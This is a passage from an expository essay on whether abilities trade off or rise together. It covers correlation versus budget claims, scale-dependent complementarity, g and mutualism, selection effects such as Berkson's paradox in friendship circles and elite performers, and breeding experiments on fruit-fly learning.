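| 0.05 | 30.7 | 81.8 | +0.38 |
| 0.074 | 0.3 | 112.2 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | −46.0 | 158.5 | −0.29 |
| 0.20 | −352.8 | 465.3 | −0.76 |

Every adviser in every row faces the same trade-off, giving up one point in one skill for each point gained in the other. The samples differ only in how much people vary in dividing their time, yet the correlation is +0.38 in one and −0.29 in another. A researcher might conclude from the first that the skills don't compete and from the second that they do. The correlation changes sign when the spread in time shares is about 0.074, because the shares and the hours then both vary by about 15% of their averages.

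The correlation also depends on the average split. If advisers put 90% of their time into law on average, a standard deviation of 0.05 in the share gives a correlation of about −0.07 instead of +0.38. The formula also assumes that hours and shares are independent. Suppose advisers with 85 hours put 40% of them into law, while those with 115 hours put in 60%, perhaps because people with more time enjoy law more. The advisers with less time score 34 in law and 51 in interviewing, and the ones with more time score 69 and 46. The advisers with more time are worse at interviewing because they chose to spend more of it on law, although they had enough time to be better at both.

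### Testing one person instead of many

The correlation claim can be stated as r > 0 in its positive version and r < 0 in its negative one, where r is the correlation between two skills in some population. The claim has to name the skills, the tests that measure them and the population. A correlation of zero or below would be evidence against the positive version if it came from a large sample of that population and the abilities themselves didn't affect who got into the sample. The sample has to be large because, with a hundred people and a true correlation of zero, chance alone will produce a correlation stronger than 0.2 in one direction or the other about one time in twenty.

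The budget claim is that when one agent's A is held fixed, an increase in one skill comes with a decrease in the other. As the table showed, no correlation across people can refute this, so researchers have to see what happens when one person's allocation changes.

*Performance trade-offs and ageing in the 'world's greatest athletes'* (Careau and Wilson, 2017) describes the same problem in sport. The body shapes and muscle fibres that help with sprinting should hinder endurance, but studies rarely detect such trade-offs, and athletes who do well in one event often do well in others. Differences in overall quality between athletes may hide a trade-off within each of them. Careau and Wilson noted that no previous study had separated correlations within individuals from correlations among them.

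Following each person over time gets closer to the budget claim, but it doesn't remove the difficulty entirely. The covariance formula applies to one adviser's years as it does to a hundred advisers in one year. If Ruth's free time varies a lot from year to year but the way she divides it hardly changes, both of her skills will grow quickly in years when she has more time and slowly in years when she has less. Her record would then show a positive correlation, even though every hour she spent on law was an hour she couldn't spend on interviewing.

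An experiment can test the strict budget claim by fixing the hours of training. Suppose two hundred advisers each get exactly 100 hours, and a coin toss decides whether each adviser spends 60 on law and 40 on interviewing, or the other way round. If the claim is true, the group with more law training will score 60 in law and 40 in interviewing, while the other group will score 40 in law and 60 in interviewing. If the group with more law training did no worse at interviewing, that would be evidence against the claim.

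The most likely reason for such a result is transfer, where training in one skill improves another. Suppose every hour also adds half a point to the skill that the adviser isn't practising. The group with more law training then scores 80 in law and 70 in interviewing, and the other group scores the reverse. Everyone has gained, but ten more points in law still mean ten fewer in interviewing. Moving an hour from interviewing to law now changes each score by half a point instead of a whole one, so the skills still trade off one for one. The trade-off disappears only if an hour on law does as much for interviewing as an hour of interviewing practice would. Transfer also affects the correlation. With a standard deviation of 0.10 in the shares, half a point of transfer per hour would raise it from −0.29 to +0.66.

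The experiment tests only a claim about time. Del Giudice and Crespi list several other resources that a cognitive system uses up, including energy, physical machinery such as neurons and their connections, and memory or attention that different parts of the system share. A study of training hours would not refute the claim that reasoning and social skill compete for brain tissue, but to make that claim testable, its proponents would need a way to measure the tissue.

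Some budget claims have already done well in tests of this kind. Researchers have found trade-offs between speed and accuracy in many species, on tasks ranging from telling images apart to avoiding predators. Del Giudice and Crespi explain that in many models of decision-making, the decider gathers noisy evidence bit by bit, so taking longer gives a better estimate. The resource is time, which an experimenter can limit by asking for faster answers. If people could always answer faster without making more mistakes, the claim would be false.

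### Complementarity depends on the scale

Let y be some outcome that depends on two skills, s₁ and s₂. The skills are complements if

∂²y / ∂s₁∂s₂ > 0

This cross-partial derivative is the rate at which the gain from a little more s₁ changes as s₂ rises. It is positive for complements, a property economists call supermodularity, and negative for substitutes.

Suppose an adviser with neither good reasoning nor a good manner can serve one client an hour, an adviser with only one of these skills can serve two, and an adviser with both can serve four. Good reasoning adds one client an hour for a brusque adviser and two for a charming one, so the skills seem to be complements. But there are other ways to record the same work.

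| Outcome | Neither skill | Reasoning only | Manner only | Both | Gain from reasoning for a brusque adviser | Gain from reasoning for a charming adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients per hour | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of clients per hour | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Minutes per client | 60 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 30 saved | 15 saved |

The complementarity disappears on the logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal percentage changes, because reasoning doubles the output of both kinds of adviser. The skills become substitutes when output is measured in minutes per client. All of these rows are correct. Any two skills whose effects multiply are complements in the original units and neither complements nor substitutes in logarithms. This includes the multiplied scores in the toy example of social, spatial and scientific intelligence.

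Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem in research on memory. In statistics, an interaction is an effect of one thing that depends on another, so complementarity is one kind of interaction. Loftus imagined an experiment in which people try to remember something for 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and the share of correct answers falls further in one condition than in the other. This doesn't by itself show that people forget faster in that condition, because correct answers are only a sign of how good the stored information is, and theories of memory often don't specify the curve that connects the two. Loftus drew four possible curves. With two of them, people did forget faster in that condition. With another they forgot equally fast in both, and with the last they forgot more slowly.

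Thirty-three years later, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, used citations, questionnaires, textbooks and published articles to assess how well psychologists had learned the lesson. According to Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, the survey showed that experimental psychologists were still largely unaware of the problem.

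Rohrer and Arslan give an invented example in which the choice of scale would change what a company does. A firm with 10,000 employees randomly gives some of them a mentor, and also randomly decides who works on site and who works from home. Mentoring cuts the share who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among home workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The effect is larger for on-site workers in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but larger for home workers as a proportion of the original risk (76% against 30%). Logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, also gives the larger effect for home workers, because its scale stretches out probabilities near 0 and 1.

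They argue that the right scale depends on the decision. A company that wants to keep as many staff as possible right now should mentor its on-site workers. If a pandemic temporarily raised the quitting rate on site and the company is planning for afterwards, the logistic scale may be the better guide. The usual choice also differs by field. Psychologists tend to read the interaction directly from the logistic model, while many economists and sociologists insist on probabilities.

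If a given amount of intelligence raises everybody's pay by 10%, it adds more pounds to the pay of people whose other skills already earn them a high salary. Intelligence then complements those skills when the outcome is pay in pounds, but not when it is the logarithm of pay. Both are sensible outcomes to study. If a researcher measures one of them and reports that intelligence and social skill "are complements" without naming the scale, another researcher can contradict the claim without any new evidence.

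### When the scale doesn't matter

Loftus shows that crossover interactions, where the effect of one thing reverses or disappears depending on another, survive every change of scale that keeps outcomes in the same order. Suppose good reasoning helps a charming adviser see more clients but makes a brusque one see fewer, because he argues with them. No such change of scale can turn his loss into a gain. Shoes are an example of an effect that disappears, because a left shoe makes a great difference to someone who has the right one and none to someone who doesn't, whether we measure the result in miles walked or in logarithms of miles.

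Partial knowledge of the scale can also help. In Loftus's analysis, some measures rise more and more slowly as the underlying quantity increases, as recall does with continued rehearsal. Such a measure compresses differences near the top, so if the gap between two groups still widens there, it must also widen in the underlying quantity. If the gap narrows, this compression might be the only reason.

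An extreme version of this is a ceiling. Suppose the bureau's manager rates advisers from 0 to 3 on how many clients they see per hour. The four kinds of adviser would then score 1, 2, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 2, 2 and 4, and reasoning would seem to add one point regardless of the adviser's manner. With a top mark of 2.5, reasoning would seem to add one point for brusque advisers and half a point for charming ones, so the skills would look like substitutes. Rohrer and Arslan warn that rating scales in psychology often have this problem. Researchers can correct for it by treating a top score as "this much or more".

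### What "matters more" means

A complementarity claim has to specify what "matters more" means, as well as the scale. "Intelligence matters more for people with social skills" could mean that each extra point of intelligence adds more to the outcome for those people, or that intelligence predicts the outcome better among them. Rohrer and Arslan point out that a researcher can find either without the other.

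Suppose an extra IQ point goes with an extra £200 of yearly pay among both sociable and shy people, and IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in both groups. Among the shy, everything else that affects pay has a standard deviation of £4,000, so the correlation between IQ and pay is 0.6. Among the sociable, whose pay also depends on contacts and luck, that standard deviation is £7,200, and the correlation falls to about 0.38. An extra point is worth the same to both groups, even though comparing the correlations would suggest that intelligence matters more to shy people. The formula with the cross-partial describes how the £200 changes with sociability, so the correlations don't test it.

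Even a difference in the size of the effect may have another cause. Rohrer and Arslan simulated an experiment in which researchers measure people's neuroticism and then randomly assign some of them to a stress-reduction programme. In the simulation, the programme worked better for women, who were also more neurotic on average. As a result, it appeared to help neurotic people more, even after the researchers controlled for gender in the usual way. When the analysis allowed the programme's effect to differ by gender, the apparent role of neuroticism shrank from 0.33 to −0.02. Similarly, randomly assigning advisers to an interviewing course would show how much it helps clever advisers compared with others, but if clever advisers gain more, the reason could be that they have had more schooling.

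A complementarity is also hard to detect, because it is a difference between two effects. Rohrer and Arslan say that researchers need surprisingly large samples to find an interaction when the effect is only weaker in one group, not reversed. A small study that finds no complementarity is therefore weak evidence against the claim. To refute it, a study would have to be precise enough to rule out any difference large enough to matter.

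### The trap beneath a general factor

Subtracting general ability from test scores produces negative correlations between some skills, even if no skill competes with any other. People sometimes try this when scores on many tests correlate positively, because they suspect that general ability raises all the scores together and hides trade-offs.

If Ruth scores 70, 80 and 90 on three tests with the same scale, her average is 80, and subtracting it leaves −10, 0 and +10. These remainders add up to zero, as they do for everyone, because the amounts above a person's average balance the amounts below it. With only two tests, one remainder is always the negative of the other, so their correlation across people is −1, even if the tests are reading and juggling and nobody gave up practising one for the other.

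The result for any number of tests, K, follows from the same balancing. Call the remainders e₁ to e_K. Their sum is zero for every person, so it doesn't vary at all and its variance is zero. The variance of a sum equals the variances of its parts plus the covariances of all the pairs, counting each pair in both orders. If each remainder has variance v and the average covariance is c, then

K × v + K(K − 1) × c = 0

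c / v = −1 / (K − 1)

The average correlation between remainders is therefore −1 for two tests, −0.5 for three, −0.25 for five and about −0.11 for ten. If the remainders don't all vary equally, the average will differ somewhat. The original correlations make no difference. With five tests, the average would be −0.25 whether the scores correlated at 0.9 or 0.1 before the subtraction.

Instead of a plain average, researchers usually subtract the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among those tested. If it weights all the tests about evenly, the result is nearly the same as subtracting the average. For instance, Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, interprets an average correlation of −0.24 across five AI benchmarks as evidence of specialisation, though the subtraction alone would produce about −0.25.

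Individual pairs of tests can still be informative, because some correlations will be well above the average and others well below it. But the correlations can't vary independently. With five tests, the ten pairwise correlations must add up to about −2.5. If two of them are +0.5 because each pair contains two similar tests, the other eight must average about −0.44, which looks like a sharp conflict between skills.

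Researchers can avoid this trap by estimating general ability from one set of tests and looking for trade-offs in a different set. The scores left over in the second set after removing general ability don't have to add up to zero, so their correlations aren't forced to be negative. The estimate of general ability will be imperfect, and this will tend to make the correlations slightly positive, so a clearly negative one would be a real finding, though only about differences between people. The advisers with more time who preferred law would also produce a negative correlation, and only an experiment that changed how they spent their hours would show how much other skill they gave up for an extra point in law.

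### The claims and their tests

In the table, s₁ and s₂ are two skills, A is the amount of a named resource, B is the share of it that goes to s₁, r is a correlation across individuals, and y is an outcome on a named scale.

| Claim | Formula | Test | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | s₁ = A × B and s₂ = A × (1 − B), so with A fixed, more s₁ means less s₂ | Fix A, assign B at random and measure both skills | Agents who put more of A into s₁ do at least as well at s₂ as those who put in less |
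| Correlation, positive version | r > 0 in a named population | Measure both skills in a large, representative sample | r is zero or negative |
| Correlation, negative version | r < 0 in a named population | Measure both skills in a large, representative sample | r is zero or positive |
| Complementarity | ∂²y / ∂s₁∂s₂ > 0 | Raise s₁ at random and compare the gain in y at low and high levels of s₂, allowing for other differences that go with s₂ | The gain in y is no larger at high levels of s₂, in a study precise enough to detect a difference that matters |

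## Do people's abilities rise together, and why can it look otherwise?

Testing whether abilities are positively correlated requires a large sample from a named population, and psychologists have collected such samples for more than a century. These samples leave little doubt that scores on almost any two cognitive tests are positively correlated. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and g summarises the correlations.

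### How strong the pattern is

In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He compared their performance in classics, French, English, maths, music and telling musical pitches apart. All fifteen correlations between pairs of these were positive, ranging from 0.40 to 0.83. Oddly, pitch correlated more strongly with classics (0.66) than with music (0.40).

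Adults' abilities also tend to rise together. In a sample of Scottish people who took an eleven-part Wechsler intelligence test, all 55 correlations between parts were positive. They averaged 0.42 and ranged from 0.14, between repeating digits and assembling objects, to 0.72, between vocabulary and general knowledge.

Psychologists usually express the strength of the pattern as the share of the variance in scores that g explains. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first principal component captures

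share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With eleven tests and r = 0.42, the share is 47%, and figures between 40% and 50% are typical. Eleven uncorrelated tests would still give a share of 1/11, or 9%, and three would give 1/3, or 33%, so a share of 40% indicates much stronger correlations among eleven tests than among three.

John Carroll reanalysed several hundred sets of test scores in *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) and found a general factor above narrower ones, such as verbal and spatial ability. Because most of those data came from Western countries, Warne and Burningham (2019) looked for the general factor in 97 samples from 31 non-Western countries and found it in nearly all of them. The first factor explained about 46% of the variance on average.

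Some researchers have tried to eliminate the correlations between abilities. Louis Thurstone proposed in the 1930s that the mind has seven separate primary abilities, and he built tests to measure each one. Scores on his tests still correlated, and together they produced a strong general factor.

With a correlation of 0.42, many people are still strong in one ability and weak in another. If scores follow a bell curve, about 64 in every 100 people who are above average on one test are also above average on the other, and 36 are below. So people with a large vocabulary and a poor sense of space are easy to find.

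The pattern also covers only what the tests measure. A typical battery tests words, numbers, shapes, memory and speed, but not whether people trust you, whether you finish what you start, or whether you notice that a client is about to cry. Ruth's brusqueness with tenants wouldn't show up in it. In the comments under *Are smart people's personal experiences biased against general intelligence?*, tailcalled cited a study in which agreeableness, a personality trait close to niceness, correlated with a cognitive test at −0.06, which is practically zero. So there is very strong evidence that scores on different mental tests correlate positively, but this positive manifold doesn't cover the relationship between intelligence and kindness.

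### Three explanations in which skills don't help each other

Psychologists agree that scores on different ability tests correlate, but they disagree about why. The reason matters for the "no free lunch" question because only one of the four main explanations involves one skill improving another.

Spearman thought abilities rise together because they share a common cause. Performance on every test depends to some degree on a person's general ability, which he compared to mental energy. Later researchers proposed more concrete candidates, such as the speed of mental processing, working memory (holding information in mind while using it) or brain size. In the simplest version of this model, a person's score on a test is their general ability multiplied by a number for that test, called its loading, plus something specific to the test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of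 their loadings, so loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 give a correlation of 0.42.

Spearman saw that this predicts a pattern among any four tests. If they are split into two pairs, the product of the two pairs' correlations should be the same however the tests are paired, because each product contains the same four loadings. In his school data, the correlation of classics with maths (0.70) times that of French with music (0.57) is 0.40, and the correlation of classics with music (0.63) times that of French with maths (0.67) is 0.42. The products no longer match in more varied sets of tests, because two verbal tests correlate more than a single cause allows. Modern versions of the theory keep the general factor and add narrower ones.

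If this explanation is right, vocabulary and reasoning are linked because both reflect the same underlying ability, so learning new words wouldn't make someone reason better.

Godfrey Thomson thought the correlations could arise without any general ability. He proposed that the mind has a huge number of small, independent processes and that each test draws on a sample of them. If every test uses a random half of these processes, any two tests share a quarter of them. That is half of what each test uses, so the two correlate at 0.5. If one test uses a fraction p of the processes and the other a fraction q, the correlation is √p × √q. This has the same form as Spearman's product of loadings, so a table of correlations can't show which theory is right.

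*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, by van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, lists three objections that earlier psychologists raised against Thomson's theory that tests correlate because they share mental processes. First, some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, though they should use few processes. Second, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, though they should share most of their processes, while some seemingly unrelated tests correlate strongly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas Thomson's theory predicts a general decline.

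Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory (2016) keeps the idea of shared processes but gives some of them a special role. Nearly every test needs a few executive processes, such as controlling attention and keeping a goal in mind, as well as processes specific to words or shapes. Strength in one kind can't make up for weakness in the other. A person who loses track of a puzzle's goal will fail it, however well she can picture rotating shapes. Because the executive processes limit performance on many different tests, scores on those tests correlate. In this theory, g summarizes the overlap and doesn't cause anything.

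Under either of these theories, practice that improved a shared process would raise scores on every test that depends on it. The gains would come from the shared process, not from one skill improving the other.

### Mutualism

In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues suggested a fourth explanation, that mental abilities rise together because they help one another grow. Better short-term memory, for instance, helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies help her use her memory more efficiently. They draw an analogy with lakes. If researchers surveyed several small lakes and found that the better ones were better on every measure, from water quality to the variety of plants and fish, they wouldn't need a general factor to explain it, because the parts of a lake support one another.

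Their equation gives the rate at which ability i grows in one person:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the limit set by the person's resources, such as the size and speed of the relevant brain systems. Without the second half of the equation, the ability would rise along an S-shaped curve and level off at Kᵢ. The second half adds the help from all the other abilities, and the weight Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. People differ in their starting levels, growth rates and limits, but the weights are the same for everyone.

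To find where an ability stops growing, set the rate to zero and divide through by aᵢxᵢ. This leaves

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Suppose there are only two abilities, reasoning and vocabulary, and each helps the other with a weight of 0.2. Someone whose own resources would take them to 60 in reasoning and 40 in vocabulary instead reaches about 71 and 54, so both abilities gain, with no trade-off between them.

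The model also produces the positive manifold when people's limits on different abilities are uncorrelated. If two abilities have such limits and the limits vary equally, the adult abilities correlate at 2M/(1 + M²), which is 0.38 for M = 0.2. With more abilities, much weaker help is enough. If there are ten and each helps each of the others with a weight of only 0.07, every pair correlates at about 0.42. Van der Maas and colleagues add that the positive manifold can remain when some of the weights are zero or negative. As an example of a negative weight, they note that the time it takes to become an expert at chess may rule out becoming an expert at something else.

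Mutualism doesn't rule out a fixed budget, and neither did transfer between law and interviewing. If the limits on vocabulary and reasoning come out of one fixed budget, then with weights of 0.2, moving a point from vocabulary to reasoning leaves reasoning 0.83 higher and vocabulary 0.83 lower.

### Do abilities really help each other grow?

A single round of testing can't distinguish mutualism from a common cause, because both lead to positive correlations. But the two theories imply different changes over time. If vocabulary helps reasoning, then among people who reason equally well at the start, those with larger vocabularies should improve more at reasoning.

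Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, tested this on 785 people aged 14 to 25. The participants defined words and chose the missing piece of visual patterns, and 566 of them came back about a year and a half later to do it again. The researchers modelled each person's gain on one test as

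gain in Y₁ = β × (first score on Y₁) + γ × (first score on Y₂)

and looked at γ, the coupling between the abilities. In their common-cause model there is no coupling, because a general ability drives both scores. A third account, investment theory, says that people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge, so reasoning should predict gains in vocabulary and not the reverse. Mutualism predicts coupling in both directions.

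Vocabulary and reasoning each predicted gains in the other, with standardised coefficients of 0.20 from vocabulary to reasoning and 0.14 from reasoning to vocabulary. These effects are modest, accounting for 4% and 2% of the differences in how much people improved. The mutualism model fitted the data far better than its rivals, even after a penalty for its extra parameter.

*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* replicated the result in 2019, and the coupling was stronger in young children than it had been in adolescents, as Kievit and colleagues had predicted. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* also found couplings, between 0.13 and 0.28, using a different reasoning test. It tested children, some with a language disorder, three times between the ages of 7 and 13.

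Other processes could produce these numbers, however. Kievit and colleagues suggest, for example, that a teenager with a large vocabulary may seem clever to her teachers and end up in harder classes, which then improve her reasoning. They also admit that two tests are a rather crude measure of g.

Measurement error can also produce coupling. Suppose nobody's ability changes, vocabulary and reasoning scores correlate at 0.4, and each test correlates at 0.9 with its own retest. Someone with a strong vocabulary score and a weak reasoning score probably scored below her true reasoning ability, so she'll tend to do better next time. This gives a coupling of about 0.11, which is half of the larger effect that Kievit and colleagues found and most of the smaller one. Their tests were about as reliable as the ones in this example. In younger children, whose scores are often noisier, the false coupling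 could be larger.

An experiment that deliberately improved one ability and tested whether others followed would be more convincing, as van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers have run many experiments of roughly this kind with memory exercises, chess lessons, music lessons and video games. Sala and colleagues (2019) pooled the results and found that people got better at tasks similar to the ones they had practised. The benefit on unrelated tasks was about zero when the comparison group also did an activity and the analysis accounted for unpublished failures.

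Schooling does better, with each extra year adding an estimated one to five IQ points (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018). But school teaches many skills at once, so a pupil may improve on several tests because she practised each of the skills they measure.

The training results count against the claim that chess lessons improve reasoning, but they are weaker evidence against mutualism than they look. In the ten-ability example, where each weight is 0.07, a change that raises one ability by ten points raises each of the others by only about 1.6, and only after they have all had time to grow. A programme that improved memory by half a standard deviation, which would be a great success, would then improve reasoning by 0.08 of a standard deviation, an effect that takes thousands of people to detect. The effect of abilities on one another might well be strong enough to make them rise together over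 a childhood but too weak to notice after six weeks of brain training.

Kievit and colleagues think common causes and mutualism most likely both operate, with mutualism amplifying differences already present in early childhood. The evidence fits this reasonably well, but it doesn't yet show how much of the positive manifold comes from skills helping one another.

### Weaker correlations among the able

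Spearman also noticed that scores on different tests correlate less strongly among able people than among less able ones. Psychologists call this Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Tucker-Drob (2009) tested it on a nationally representative sample of more than 6,000 Americans aged 4 to 101 and found consistent support for it.

Process overlap theory offers one explanation for why abilities correlate less strongly among more able people. Weak control of attention can lower a person's scores on every test. Once attention is no longer the bottleneck, each score depends on the processes specific to that test, which vary separately. Another possible explanation is a ceiling like the one on the manager's ratings of advisers, because scores bunched near the top mark tend to correlate weakly with other scores.

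Correlations between abilities are smaller among able people, but still positive. If the correlation between two abilities dropped from 0.42 to 0.25, the share of people above average on one who are below average on the other would rise from 36% to 42%. Someone with clever colleagues would therefore meet people with uneven abilities somewhat more often, but wouldn't find that the best mathematicians were the worst writers. Seeing that pattern would require a different kind of distortion.

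### How a trade-off appears among the people you know

A selection effect is a correlation that appears or reverses because we observe only some individuals. Statisticians also call it collider bias or Berkson's paradox. tailcalled uses it to explain Taleb's view.

The post simulates ten thousand people with two traits, g and awareness of rare events, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The traits correlate at +0.3, so smarter people tend to be more aware of rare events. In the simulation, Taleb only spends time with people whose two scores total more than 3. We can work out what he sees without running the program.

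Call the two traits g and b, and take their sum S = g + b and their difference D = g − b. Then

Var(S) = 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6

Var(D) = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.4

The correlation between g and b is (Var(S) − Var(D)) / (Var(S) + Var(D)), which gives 1.2/4 = 0.3, as expected. For traits that follow a bell curve, the sum S and the difference D are independent, so choosing friends by S changes the spread of S but not of D.

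The cut-off of 3 is 3/√2.6 = 1.86 standard deviations above the average sum, and only about 3% of people pass it. Most of them pass narrowly, so their sums are all quite similar. The formula for the spread of a bell curve's tail is

remaining variance = original variance × (1 − λ(λ − α))

where α is the cut-off in standard deviations and λ is the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the area beyond it. With α = 1.86, λ is 2.25, so the variance of S falls from 2.6 to 0.32. Among Taleb's friends the correlation is

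(0.32 − 1.4) / (0.32 + 1.4) = −0.63

Everyone Taleb knows has a high total of the two traits, and they differ mainly in how that total is divided, so a friend with more of one trait usually has less of the other. With this rule, Taleb would see a trade-off unless the traits correlated at about 0.75 or more in the whole population.

The same thing happens with real test scores. In *Berkson Goes to College*, Downey used data on about 1,400 young Americans who had taken the SAT, a university entrance exam with separate maths and verbal scores. Across the whole group, the two scores correlated at 0.73. He then applied hypothetical admissions cutoffs. Among students with a combined score of at least 1320, the correlation was −0.33. At a hypothetical college that admitted students with at least 1220 but lost those above 1320 to better colleges, it was about −0.8. Downey ended by asking universities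 to send him their own figures.

His −0.33 is more negative than the roughly −0.08 the bell-curve formula would predict. Real scores don't follow the curve exactly, and the SAT has a maximum score. Chance could also explain part of the gap, because only a few dozen of the 1,400 students would score above 1320.

### Does the illusion depend on who your friends are?

Readers of tailcalled's post raised several objections, and the most damaging was about the rule for choosing friends. The table uses the same bell-curve formulas to show what different observers would see if the two traits correlate at +0.3 in the population.

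| Whom the observer meets | Correlation among them |
|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.30 |
| People with g more than 2 standard deviations above average | +0.11 |
| People whose two traits sum to more than 3 | −0.63 |
| People whose two traits sum to between −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.89 |

Somebody who picks friends only for being clever sees a weaker correlation that is still positive. One reader thought this might be his own case, since the clever people he knew also seemed nicer, more forgiving and readier to admit mistakes. (He also considered the possibility that he was simply biased in favour of clever people.)

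The last row is the basis of another objection. If the most impressive people ignore someone in the middle, and she ignores the least impressive, she sees only people with similar totals. The apparent trade-off is then even stronger for her than for Taleb. If everybody sees it, it can't explain why clever people in particular would come to distrust intelligence.

tailcalled answered by changing the rule. Suppose people like to be around others of similar intelligence, so that someone whose g is far from the observer's needs an unusual amount of the other trait to make up for it. An observer of average intelligence then sees a positive correlation. One with an IQ of 140 still sees a negative one, because most of the people available to him are less intelligent than he is, and the further below him they are, the more of the other trait they need. The critic replied that tailcalled had now chosen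 two rules, each of which happened to support the conclusion, and that friendship takes two people. If friends had to choose each other, a person's circle might have no strong slope at all.

Another reader tried to combine the two positions by suggesting that almost everybody wants to know Taleb, so his own preferences determine who is around him. In this view, ordinary people's circles depend as much on who will accept them, and they see no particular trend. This is plausible enough, but nobody in the thread had data on anyone's friends.

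Someone else pointed out that the illusion might undo itself. If a clever person concludes from his friends that intelligence goes with bad judgement, he'll stop choosing clever friends, and the correlation will disappear. tailcalled answered that people may not choose clever company on purpose. Jobs, universities and hobbies sort them, and that sorting continues even if someone stops valuing intelligence.

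The simulation shows that a person could see a strong trade-off between two traits that actually rise together. We don't know whether this happened to Taleb, or happens to clever people generally, because nobody has collected the data on their acquaintances. The explanation is better supported when an institution chooses the people, because admissions offices and employers often write down their selection rules.

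### Early stars and late ones

A much larger dispute of the same kind began in December 2025, when *Science* published the review *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025). It brought together 19 datasets on 34,839 international performers, including Olympic athletes, Nobel laureates, leading chess players and famous composers. The results look like a trade-off between being good early and being good later.

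They report that nearly 90% of the top young performers and the top adult performers in a field are different people. The very best adults had usually performed worse when young than the adults ranked just below them. The 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had lower citation rankings early in their careers than the 1,595 nominees who never won. Chess players who reached the world's top three were rated 48 points higher at their peak than those who reached fourth to tenth, but 62 points lower at age 14. World-class athletes had practised their main sport less than national-class athletes had, and other sports more.

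Early success still matters despite the 90% figure, as Güllich and colleagues say. Athletes who reach international junior championships have 49 times other athletes' odds of reaching the senior ones. Suppose 1,000 of 105,000 young athletes compete internationally as juniors. According to the review, 18% of such juniors, or 180 in this example, go on to compete internationally as seniors. The review also reports that 72% of senior internationals had not been junior internationals, so another 463 seniors would come from the other 104,000 athletes. Of the 1,463 people who competed internationally at one age or the other, only 180, or 12%, would have done so at both. Yet a junior international would have an 18% chance of competing internationally as a senior, compared with less than 0.5% for everyone else.

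In the whole population, early and late performance have a very strong positive relationship. The relationship is negative only among the elite. Michel Nivard, quoted in the Danish blog post *Selektions bias* (Punditokraterne, 2025), calls this "the mechanical consequence of selection". *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on research into expertise, similarly argues that selection alone can produce these reversals, because outstanding adult performance is rare and depends on many factors. It supports this argument with simulations and with records that follow chess players and athletes over time.

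Güllich and colleagues considered whether their results were a statistical artefact, caused either by restriction of range, where a correlation shrinks because the people in a sample are alike, or by regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme the next time. They reject both because, they argue, neither fits a negative association or the finding that what predicts success among the young predicts the opposite among top adults. This is a fair reply to the claim that the range was merely narrow, which would weaken a correlation without reversing it. But this reply doesn't address Nivard's objection, because a selection effect can reverse a correlation.

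But the critics' explanation, like tailcalled's, works only with the right selection rule. If researchers choose people purely for their adult performance, the correlation with early performance weakens but stays positive. In the bell-curve model, this is like choosing friends only for being clever, and the correlation falls from 0.30 to 0.11 in the earlier example. It turns negative if early performance also helps people into the sample by some other route. For example, a former prodigy who stalls at national level may keep his funding, his place in the squad and his entry in the records, while a late starter only gets noticed by becoming world-class. Comparing those two groups would make a slow start look like an advantage.

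This could easily have happened with athletes, and perhaps with Nobel nominees, whose early fame may have got them nominated. It doesn't explain the chess result well, because the players were selected only by their adult ranking. But that result compares just fifteen players with nine, so a few unusual careers could account for the whole 62-point difference.

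## What do people and animals give up for greater ability?

Breeding experiments are much better evidence of trade-offs than lists of champions and laureates, which can't show whether anyone lost one ability by gaining another. If researchers breed animals for one ability over many generations, and another trait gets worse in them but not in relatives that reproduced at random, the gain and the loss are probably connected.

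### Flies that learn

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, let flies lay eggs on either of two fruit jellies, one of which contained quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid. A few hours later, they offered the flies the same two jellies without quinine and raised the next generation from eggs laid on the jelly that hadn't been bitter. Flies that remembered which jelly had been bitter therefore left more descendants.

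The experiment ran for 51 generations. From about the fifteenth, the flies were much better at avoiding the jelly that had been bitter. They also did better with jellies their ancestors had never encountered, so they hadn't merely inherited a dislike of one fruit.

The following year, *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2003) reported that larvae from the better-learning populations were consistently worse than larvae from unselected ones at competing for scarce food. The larvae didn't need to learn anything to compete, so the loss came with the capacity to learn, whether or not they used it.

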